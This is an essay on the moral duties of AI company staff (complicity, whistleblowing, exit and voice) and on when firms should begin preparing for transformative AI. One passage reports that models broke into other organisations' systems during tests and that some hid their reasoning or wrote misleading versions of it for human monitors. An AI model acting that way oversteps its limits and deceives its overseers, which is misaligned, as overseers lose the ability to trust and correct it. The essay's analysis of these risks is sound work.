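In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in government. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge officials individually, by asking whether what they did or failed to do contributed to the result, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He thought it too simple to blame the leader, who may not have known what subordinates were doing, or the whole organisation, in which some people knew and did far more than others. On his view, an official's responsibility does not shrink just because more people share it.

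An employee might answer that her own contribution was too small to matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of a thousand victims. Together, the torturers leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

Christopher Kutz reached a similar conclusion in *Complicity* (2000). He argued that people who intentionally take part in a group's common project are accountable for what the group does, whether or not they make a difference. One of his examples was the Allied bombing of Dresden, which no single airman could have prevented by staying on the ground.

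The comparison with AI companies is imperfect, since nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI is trying to destroy a city. But their staff do share a plan to build a model that many of them think is dangerous. If the company takes reasonable care, they have done nothing wrong by helping, even if the model later causes harm. If the company is reckless, they may be complicit in its recklessness, to a degree that depends on what they knew, how much they contributed and how easily they could have refused.

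A safety researcher, an engineer who trains models and a salesperson owe different things because they contribute and know different things. The engineer contributes most directly to the model's dangerous abilities. The researcher knows most about the danger, and managers may rely on her test results when they decide whether to release the model. The salesperson brings in money for the next training run but may know no more about the risks than a newspaper reader does.

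Professional codes place duties on at least the first two. Under the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), computing professionals must report signs that a system might cause harm. If leaders do nothing, they may need to blow the whistle, but only after checking the facts carefully, because a mistaken report can also do harm. The code also calls for extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should keep reassessing them or not deploy it. The ACM can expel members who ignore the code, but programmers, unlike doctors, don't need a licence to keep working.

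### "Someone less careful would take my place"

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who can have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George hates the work. But if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue it with more zeal. Many AI researchers reason about their own jobs as George's friends might advise him to:

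1. If I leave, the company will soon fill my post.
2. My successor will do the dangerous part of the work about as well as I do.
3. My successor will take less care than I would.
4. I should judge my choice by the difference it makes to the outcome.
5. I should therefore stay.

The argument works best where the job is easy to fill and the employee uses her position to make the work safer. It is weaker for people with rare skills, because their departure might delay a project for months. The company may also hire their successor from a rival, which slows the rival down.

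Suppose a safety researcher believes that her company's next model has a 100 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if she stays and says nothing. A less careful successor would miss some faults and raise the chance to 103. She wants the company to adopt a safeguard that would lower it by 20. If she objects from inside, there is a 10% chance that managers adopt the safeguard and a 20% chance that they push her out and bring in the successor. If she resigns in public, there is a 5% chance that the publicity forces them to adopt it. Her options come out as follows:

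- Staying silent leaves the risk at 100.
- Objecting gives 100 − (0.10 × 20) + (0.20 × 3) = 98.6.
- Leaving gives 100 + 3 − (0.05 × 20) = 102.

The company could replace the salesperson at once with someone just like her, and managers are less likely to listen to her about safety. Suppose, then, that she has a 1% chance of success if she objects and a 0.5% chance if she resigns. In that case she should stay and object. Now suppose that everything is the same for the engineer, except that he is hard to replace. His departure would delay the model and give the safety team time for more tests, which lowers the risk by 2.

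| Chance of catastrophe, in 10,000 | Stay silent | Stay and object | Leave in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 100 | 98.6 | 102 |
| Engineer who trains models | 100 | 97.6 | 97 |
| Salesperson | 100 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

All of these numbers are invented, and different guesses could reverse some of the results. For example, the engineer's departure might raise the risk if it let a more careless rival take the lead. But silence ranks last for the engineer and the salesperson, and below objecting for the researcher. The replaceability argument is a reason to stay in a job, but people often use it as though it were also a reason to keep quiet there.

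Williams objected to the idea that George should judge his choice only by its outcome. A hired killer can't excuse himself by pointing out that the client would have found someone else. If a job is itself seriously wrong, the fact that someone else would do it doesn't make it acceptable. So the argument that someone else would take the job can help an employee choose between defensible jobs, but it can't show that a particular job is defensible.

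Another problem is that the employee supplies the numbers herself, and if she wants to stay, she has a motive to think badly of her successor and of the company's rivals. Zarkesh (2026) describes that motive from experience in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and quit in the summer of 2026. Staff believed that Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to do good, which made it easier for them to justify compromises that kept the company near the front. A more charitable view of OpenAI would have made their own work harder to defend. Zarkesh saw the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving.

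People who quit have a motive too, since they would like to believe they were right to quit. But Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a lot of credit, including for its published safety research and for delaying its next large training run, and that makes the criticism more believable.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of responding to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. Managers listen more closely to critics who might leave, but if the people who care most leave first, the organisation loses its best critics.

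Hirschman harshly criticized American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose predictable objections were easy to discount, and they gave up their strongest weapon, resigning in protest. A safety researcher who objects at every meeting but would never leave may have much less than a 10% chance of being heard.

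AI employees have combined resigning and speaking out in several ways. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published the letter "A Right to Warn". According to The Hill, they argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking. They asked the companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism.

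Two years later, on July 28, 2026, a much larger group of employees from several frontier developers signed and published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that once AI automates AI research, AI's capabilities may grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

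The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The companies also responded favorably. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that the world would at some point need to pace the rate of AI advancement, and Anthropic as saying that its own research pointed to the need for such tools.

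Signing took little courage when the boss had signed too, so the letter is weak evidence that staff can say things their employers dislike. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous in the copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Some may have valued their privacy, but others may have doubted that their employers' approval would last.

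The letter let employees of rival companies discover how many others shared their worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave that as his reason for signing, and said he wanted the laboratories to start designing such tools without waiting for the government. Google and OpenAI staff had used the same method earlier in 2026, in a dispute over military AI. They wrote in a joint letter, quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that the other would give in. They said this could work only "if none of us know where the others stand".

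In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a long post online. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his judgement that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the risks but were racing anyway, on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. He also addressed the replaceability argument. In Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which translates the post into Turkish, he urges researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions instead of putting their heads down and telling themselves that it is happening anyway.

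Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any particular lapse. In *Scoop*, an Axios interview, he told Mills (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. Outsiders could therefore learn from his resignation what an informed person expected, but they had little to investigate. They had even less when Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026. Sharma wrote in his farewell letter that employees constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

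Coxon's case was unusual because colleagues who stayed backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that concern grows with seniority. Neither appears to have lost his job over it. Coxon's exit may have drawn more attention to their statements, an effect the calculation above leaves out.

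It is unclear whether any of this changed what the company did. Amodei published an essay about pacing the frontier later that month, and by late November Anthropic had let in outside evaluators and moved a substantial number of researchers to safety, according to Zarkesh. But the company also had other reasons to act, because its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

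By then some employees were worried about unreleased models. On November 24, Mills (2026), in another Axios *Scoop*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many staff no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

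OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that its responsibility began in training, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed work on a recent model to improve security. Because the sources are unnamed, readers cannot tell how many employees share these fears or how close the sources were to the tests.

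One option being discussed inside the companies was to keep future frontier models for internal use. If they did, employees would be almost the only people who could see what the most capable systems were doing, and the case for a duty to speak up would be stronger than it was in 2024.

### What speaking up costs

Much of an AI employee's pay comes as shares that vest, or become the employee's to keep, only after a set time at the company. At Anthropic the first shares vest after six months, and Coxon left after four. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Most of his former colleagues do stand to gain from a higher valuation, so they lose money if a warning slows the company down.

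Contracts can also penalise employees for speaking out. Every technology firm has a legitimate need for confidentiality agreements, which forbid employees to reveal company secrets. But some firms have also used non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism even if it is true and contains no secrets. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff to sign one or risk losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped to write *AI 2027*, refused, although he thought it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. Anthropic gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements that July.

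The law now protects some warnings, depending on who gives them and who receives them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois included similar protections in its SB 315. But California defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes safety researchers, but it may exclude engineers and almost certainly excludes salespeople. Excluded employees would have to rely on California's general protection for workers who report suspected violations of the law.

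Federal securities law protects more employees but covers fewer kinds of danger. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected any employee who reports that the company has misled investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission also bars companies, listed or not, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible violations to it. Another federal law lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

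These laws do little to protect someone who goes to a newspaper, or who is worried about a danger that breaks no law and falls outside the state acts. European Union rules, by contrast, can protect a person who goes public after official channels have failed or when the danger is imminent.

Company policies could fill some of the gaps. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reported in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that only two of nine developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. The institute scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 features of its policy and gave no points where it found no information. The scores for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rest largely on the companies' survey answers.

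| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymous two-way contact with investigators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for complaints about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the media as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
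| Checks for retaliation after the investigation ends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The remaining four, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, averaged 0.5 or less. Anthropic scored zero for complaints about executives, which is awkward because a decision by its leaders may be what its staff most need to report. The institute's reviewers thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not live up to their policies in practice. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic.

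These risks limit what anyone can demand of an employee. A junior engineer whose visa depends on the job may have good reason not to risk it over a vague worry. A senior engineer who is already rich has a weaker excuse, even though he stands to lose more money.

The safety researcher owes her employer and the public accurate results. She should refuse to approve a test she doubts, and put her objection in writing so that directors cannot later claim nobody warned them. The engineer can tell his manager in advance what he would refuse to do, such as training a model after someone has switched off its monitoring. The salesperson can do little about how the company trains its models, and she has a fair reason to stay, since the company could replace her. But if a manager asks her to assure a hospital that a model is safe for a use nobody has tested, she should say no.

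## The case for planning early whatever the timeline

A company that accepts a duty of care can still argue for starting later, because transformative AI may be decades away and safeguards that engineers build in 2040 would benefit from everything people learn before then. The company can decide whether it can safely wait, even without knowing when transformative AI will arrive, by comparing how long each safeguard takes to build with how much notice of the danger it is likely to get.

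### Lead time and warning time

A company can safely wait for a clear sign of danger before it starts preparing only if the warning time, from the sign to the danger itself, is at least as long as the lead time, from starting the preparation to having it work. Suppose a company needs three years to make its data centres hard for a foreign state to break into. It can wait if it will get four years' notice, but if it gets only one, the work will be a third done when the danger arrives.

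Nobody knows the warning time beforehand, so the company has to work with probabilities. Let *P* be the probability that the danger comes with a warning shorter than the lead time. Let *B* be the harm that the preparation would avert in that case, and *C* the extra cost of preparing now rather than after the sign. The company should prepare now if

*P* × *B* > *C*

This is Learned Hand's test for carelessness, applied to when a company should take a precaution. *C* is usually less than the full price of the safeguard, because the company may have to pay for it eventually. *C* includes the interest on money spent early, the savings from waiting for better tools, and an allowance for the chance that the company would never have needed the safeguard.

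If *C* is $1 million and *B* is $200 million, the threshold for *P* is 0.5%. Someone who puts *P* at 10% expects to avert $20 million of harm for $1 million, while someone who puts it at 0.4% expects to avert only $800,000 and should wait.

The timeline affects the decision through *P*. Suppose that if transformative AI arrives by 2040, it has a 25% chance of bringing the danger in question and the warning has a 50% chance of being too short. Suppose also that if it arrives later, the company can safely wait for now. *P* is then one-eighth of the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2040.

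| Chance of transformative AI by 2040 | *P* | Expected harm averted | At a cost of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | $20 million | Prepare now |
| 20% | 2.5% | $5 million | Prepare now |
| 4% | 0.5% | $1 million | Either |
| 3.2% | 0.4% | $0.8 million | Wait |

The 20% is roughly the chance of AGI by 2039 that the Forecasting Research Institute's median answers imply, and the other figures are invented. Someone who puts the chance at 20% and someone who puts it at 80% should both pay for this safeguard, even though they disagree widely about the date. The argument therefore holds for most timelines but not all, and it depends on the safeguard's price as much as on dates. If the safeguard cost $10 million, only the person at 80% should buy it now.

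Very short timelines create a different problem, because even an immediate start may be too late. A safeguard that takes three years to build is no help against a danger that arrives in two. Strictly, *P* should exclude the futures in which this happens, unless a partly built safeguard has some value. Someone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive in 2027 has little reason to begin a five-year project and should look for something the company can finish in months.

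### Whether a clear sign will come

All of this assumes that the company will recognise the sign. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no such sign will come. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. A student who was alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, while one sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. Each person in such a room tries to look calm while checking whether anyone else is worried.

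Yudkowsky pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. People leave when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected many signs that AGI was coming, but no equivalent of a fire alarm. Until AGI exists, he thought, no event will get everyone to agree that it is close and that it is time to act.

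His historical examples are of experts who did not foresee their own success. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, by Yudkowsky's account, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose striking cases, and he acknowledged that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right. A company cannot learn from these examples how often warnings are short. But in the calculation above *P* had to exceed only 0.5%, so short warnings do not have to be common.

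A reader's reply under *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* shows how the warning could be short even if nobody made a mistake. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it lands on 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Forecasters are in the same position if transformative AI depends on an unpredictable breakthrough, but they should get more notice if it comes from steady, measurable improvement.

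Nine years later, much of what Yudkowsky predicted has held up. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists several feats once proposed as signs that AGI was near, such as winning at chess or Go and passing for a person in conversation (the Turing test). AI has since done these things without experts agreeing that AGI was close. The same page gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, but the following spring, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey still expected AGI in 2050.

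Warning signs can also reach people late. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic began around October 2025, but METR did not publish its estimate until November 2026. A bank that relied on public evidence would have lost about a year of warning, while Anthropic's staff could see the change as it happened.

Yudkowsky was less accurate in thinking that people would never be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking foolish. By late 2026 the heads of several laboratories routinely called it imminent, and more than a thousand employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Expressing alarm had become respectable, but people still disagreed about how much time was left and what companies should do.

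A company that wants to wait can choose in advance the sign that will prompt it to act. Yudkowsky used the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of astronomers learning that aliens will land in thirty years. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who seriously proposed to do nothing yet would have a schedule showing what to start and when. Another reader added that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drilled them as children, so an organisation might pick a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI and train its staff to respond to it. Directors could decide in 2026, for example, to begin a security project the day after a model completes a month of an engineer's work unaided. They should wait for that sign only if they can explain why they expect to finish the project before the danger arrives.

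### When an hour of work is worth most

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, considered when people should do different kinds of work on risks to humanity's survival. His main reason for delay was "nearsightedness", the difficulty of seeing distant dangers clearly. Someone who spends a decade on one AI risk may learn that it was the wrong risk, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. She could not have known this in advance, but she relied more on luck than necessary by working so early.

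Other work is also more valuable when it starts early. Ord called one kind "course setting", which means finding out whether an organisation is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, ideally before it wastes much effort. Building capacity early helps too, because a safety team that trains in 2026 can use its skills for longer than one that trains in 2036. Ord thought that an hour spent persuading others to join a cause could yield a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grew too quickly might lose its values or collapse.

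Ord guessed that research on a specific danger could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while an early hour spent on growth or course setting, he thought, could be worth ten times as much as a later one. These guesses depended on when roughly human-level AI would arrive. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for an even chance of it was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers in the group, which left 25 to 35 years. With fewer years remaining, people can see the danger more clearly, so Ord's reasoning supports more research on specific dangers in 2026 than it did in 2014. He remains wary of how people use dates, and in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he listed 14 mistakes that people make about AGI timelines.

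After writing the essay, Ord added a reason for early research that he had learned from Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the danger comes soon, few people will have worked on it, so each extra researcher will matter more. Suppose that researchers will have done 100 person-years of work if the danger comes in 2029, and 2,000 if it comes in 2045. Suppose also that the value of an extra year of work is proportional to one divided by that total. If there is a 10% chance of the early date and a 90% chance of the later one, the two cases contribute:

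- 2029: 0.10 ÷ 100 = 0.00100
- 2045: 0.90 ÷ 2,000 = 0.00045

The early date, though unlikely, accounts for about 69% of the expected value. Someone who thinks transformative AI is probably far off can therefore have good reason to put much of her effort into preparing for it to arrive early.

Ord's last reason for starting early was "serial depth", the number of steps that people have to finish one after another. For example, builders cannot put up the second storey of a skyscraper before the first. He was least sure of this reason, because the business examples he knew took a couple of years at most. But a company with only one year's warning would not have time to finish a two-year sequence of steps.

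The economist Robin Hanson's case for waiting relies partly on the hope that a company can make up for a late start by hiring more people once the sign appears. In the online debate *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, one participant offered a rule of thumb from software development that output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. Under that rule, a company that planned to use ten programmers and then lost half its time would need a hundred to finish the same work. Another participant replied that extra people help much more if the problem needs a single breakthrough, because many small teams can look for it independently.

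Money can sometimes speed up the search for one good idea, but it helps less with work that must be done in stages, such as rebuilding a data centre and then hiring people to try to break into it. One participant in the debate thought the safest ways of giving AI the right values might require solving philosophical problems that could take a century. If so, even a clear warning ten years ahead would come far too late.

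### Steering before the effects are known

Ord considered how researchers should spend their time. Companies also have to decide how to shape a product before they can see its effects. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology fairly easily while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become "costly and slow". An AI company might find it easy to redesign a model before release and very hard to withdraw it after a thousand hospitals have built their schedules around it.

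The dilemma is an argument for acting early only if a company can do something useful while it is still ignorant. Collingridge thought it could. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that he wanted people to make choices they could correct quickly and cheaply if they turned out to be wrong. He wanted them to keep several options open, and to prefer the one with low fixed costs when nobody could tell how much a correction would cost. He was suspicious of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power and the American space shuttle, and a frontier data centre has the same features.

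A developer that took this advice would write contracts that let it withdraw a dangerous model, and it would keep an older model ready for customers to fall back on. It would also avoid making its finances depend on releasing the next model by a particular date. All these steps help against dangers that nobody has identified yet.

Collingridge also described how planning "just in case" can go wrong. Energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and built power stations to be safe. Consumers then used the extra supply, which made the forecast look right. Genus and Stirling report that he called this the "hedging circle". AI developers could get caught in a similar circle. If each builds faster in case a rival gets there first, transformative AI will arrive sooner and everyone will have less time to prepare.

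The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, compared the dilemma with about forty years of experience and found it real but less serious than it sounds. Governments controlled many kinds of pollution, even from new technologies, because scientists already understood how the harm worked. In aviation and nuclear power, where accidents are harder to predict, relatively few operators, all competent, built several layers of protection into their equipment and routines.

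Parson put AI among the harder cases because the term covers many different abilities whose effects depend on how people use them, so a rule can easily miss its target. His analysis suggests this difficulty grows after release. Before then, a frontier model is kept in a few buildings run by skilled staff, in conditions much more like those of a nuclear plant. Afterwards, millions of people may use it for purposes its makers never considered. A developer has the most control before release, so it should do most of its testing and build most of its safeguards then.

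Parson's account of the successes also depends on a condition that may not hold for AI. Regulators usually started late and caught up, as they did when millions of dirty cars were already on the road. Parson counted this as success only if the environment could recover from the delay, without sudden collapse or permanent damage. A city can clean its air after years of smog, but a company whose model has been stolen cannot delete the thief's copies.

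### What a company can leave to later AI

A developer might reply that its future models will do the preparing. AI that is better than people at research should also be better at finding security flaws and drafting emergency plans. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait for such AI. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand today will add little if AI soon does the searching far faster. They would also postpone most work on nanotechnology because they expect it to arrive late in any burst of AI-driven progress, but they want a few people to develop expertise in it now.

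They think this plan fails if the danger comes before the AI that could deal with it. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize complete control of a country or an AI company. Asking a more capable AI to undo the coup wouldn't help, because the group would control that AI too.

The plan can also fail because a chance to act disappears long before the danger arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that governments are already setting norms for autonomous weapons. They also expected states to reach major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, when the last important one had stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Companies also set precedents when they write down how their models should behave. For example, a developer could decide now what a model should do if a president orders it to do something that may be unconstitutional. If that answer carries over to later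 models, it might influence far more important decisions than any a model faces today.

An early rule may also preserve an early mistake, as Collingridge would have warned, because a rule written in ignorance becomes hard to correct once everyone has built on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give good reasons to think that some opportunities to act are temporary, but they don't estimate how often this is the case. A company should prefer precedents that it can revise in public when it learns more.

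Their argument about delay is stronger, because AI would speed up research much more than it would speed up people. They imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier course.

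A company could also have too little warning to prepare. Replacing a chief executive can take months or years, and a treaty can take longer. Directors also need time to learn enough about a new danger to judge it. Faster AI progress would shorten the warning time but leave many of these lead times about the same. People who expect faster progress should therefore rely less on preparations that require people to learn, negotiate or come to trust one another after a warning sign appears.

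Companies can also help later AI become useful sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest gathering good training data and making it possible for officials who handle sensitive information to use advanced systems safely. They argue that getting such help even a few months earlier could be enormously valuable in a period of very rapid progress. One modest step for a developer would be to keep detailed records of how its models fail, so that a later system could study them.

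### A promise that is cheap only beforehand

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a further window, the "veil of ignorance", which closes when people find out who has won. Suppose the United States and China each wanted to get superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them, and so agree to share. Once one country had won, it would no longer have that reason to share.

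The windfall clause would apply this idea to companies. Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues proposed it in 2020, in a report for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. A company that adopts the clause makes a binding promise to give away part of its profits for the common good if they become extraordinarily large, measured as a share of world economic output. Below a threshold the company owes nothing extra, and above it the share of profits it gives away rises in steps, like income tax rates. A threshold of 1% of world output would be more than $1 trillion a year, several times what any company has ever earned in a year.

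Suppose a clause takes half of all profits above $1 trillion. A company that earned $3 trillion in a year would owe $1 trillion. But a company with only a 1% chance of ever having such a year gives up an expected $10 billion when it signs, and less in today's money if the year is far off. In return, it might win some trust from employees and officials. If its rivals sign as well, the public, including its own staff and shareholders, would get a share of the profits even if another company earned them.

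The expected cost of signing rises for a company as it becomes more likely to win. With a 30% chance of winning, the same promise costs an expected $300 billion. By November 2026 investors already valued Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion each, so both had more to lose by signing than they would have had in 2020. Companies that are far behind should find the clause attractive, but their signatures are worth less to everyone else because they are less likely to have to pay.

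The main doubt is whether a winner would pay. O'Keefe and colleagues described a contract that a court could enforce, but the company could still move its profits to another country, or spend them on chips and salaries so that it never reported a windfall. The contract could partly guard against this by using a broader measure than reported profit, or by giving a trust shares in the company beforehand. Neither would help much if the company had become more powerful than the courts.

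The promise may also disappear long before anyone owes money. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with anything beyond that going to its charity. It dropped the limit when it reorganised in October 2025, and the charity instead received ordinary shares in the business, about 26% of the total. The change was lawful, and the charity's stake is worth a great deal. But the change shows that a company can renegotiate a promise about extreme profits once those profits begin to look possible. A windfall clause would be more reliable if changing it required the consent of an outside party who would lose from the change.

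### What to start now and what can wait

Some preparations would be worth having in 2028 or in 2050, and others lose most of their value if transformative AI comes late.

| Preparation | Worth starting at almost any timeline? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security for trained models | Yes | Thieves have reason to steal today's models |
| Staff who can test models for dangerous abilities | Yes | Their skills carry over to later models |
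| A written list of signs and the action each one triggers | Yes | It costs little, and directors can revise it |
| Contracts that let the company withdraw a model | Yes | Customers resist new terms once they depend on the model |
| A windfall clause | Yes, if a company can make it binding | It becomes expensive once a winner is in sight |
| Research on a flaw found only in current designs | Only if AI comes soon | Later designs may not share the flaw |
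| Moving most product engineers to safety work | Only if AI comes soon | The company loses income every year it waits |
| A crash programme to protect one data centre from foreign states | Only if AI comes soon | Newer sites may replace it before the danger comes |

A company should adopt cheap measures that help at any date without waiting for forecasters to agree. For other measures, it has to estimate *P*. If moving most of its engineers costs fifty times as much as training a small testing team but would avert only ten times as much harm, *P* must be five times as high to justify the move. The company can still fund a small amount of the more expensive work as insurance, as Cotton-Barratt's argument suggests. Ord would also fund some early research on specific dangers to learn whether they are credible, since that helps with course setting.

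How early a company needs to plan also depends on its role. Chip suppliers and banks can take cheap precautions against an emergency without believing in short timelines. A publisher of open models has a stricter deadline, because it has to start work on a safeguard early enough to finish before release, whatever it thinks about when transformative AI will arrive. But the publisher also chooses the release date, so it can postpone the release if a safeguard is not ready.

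## The objection that planning now is premature

The economist Robin Hanson agrees that AI will eventually deserve a good deal of safety work, but he thinks most of that work should wait. He explained why in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) and again in his essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), where he asked readers to tell him what he was missing. His case has five premises:

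1. People will know more about the problem later.
2. Money invested now will pay for a larger effort later.
3. Progress comes in small steps, so problems will show themselves in time.
4. Useful safety work needs a concrete design to examine.
5. A field of research is worth building only just before people need it.

Hanson thought someone had to keep asking whether it was time to start planning, but that a dozen people, or at most about a hundred, could do that. They might set up a tracking system so that everyone else would know when to begin. In 2019 he expected human-level AI to take at least a century, and perhaps several.

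Hanson accepted one exception. Eliezer Yudkowsky had described a scenario nicknamed "foom", in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else and overwhelms the world. Hanson agreed that if this were likely, people who couldn't predict when it would happen would have to prepare at once. But he thought it unlikely because technical progress doesn't usually happen that way.

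### Small steps or big leaps

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few large breakthroughs instead of many small improvements. Suppose human-level AI is on average two centuries away. If it depends on one breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, the chance of it next year is 1 in 200, which Hanson conceded was high enough to act on. If it depends on many small advances, the lucky and unlucky years cancel out, so AI arrives within perhaps 20 years of the expected date and is too unlikely next year to worry about.

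A simple model shows how much this matters. Let AI require a fixed number of breakthroughs, one after another, all equally hard and each liable to come at any moment. With 100 of them, the arrival date typically differs from the average by about 10%, as in Hanson's example. The chance that the last breakthrough comes within 25 years is then:

| Breakthroughs needed | Average wait of 200 years | Average wait of 40 years | Average wait of 25 years |
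|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 46% | 63% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 36% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 24% | 57% |
| 100 | Practically nil | Below 0.01% | 51% |

Lumpiness determines whether there is a real risk if the average wait is 200 years, but it hardly matters if the wait is 25 years. Hanson's point about small steps is therefore a reason to wait only if one also shares his long timeline. Someone who expects smooth progress and human-level AI around 2050 has a fairly reliable deadline to work towards.

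Hanson cited the history of innovation as evidence that progress is smooth. The best locomotives improved fairly steadily from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. In every academic field, including mathematics, the few most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. He admitted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but said it was no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

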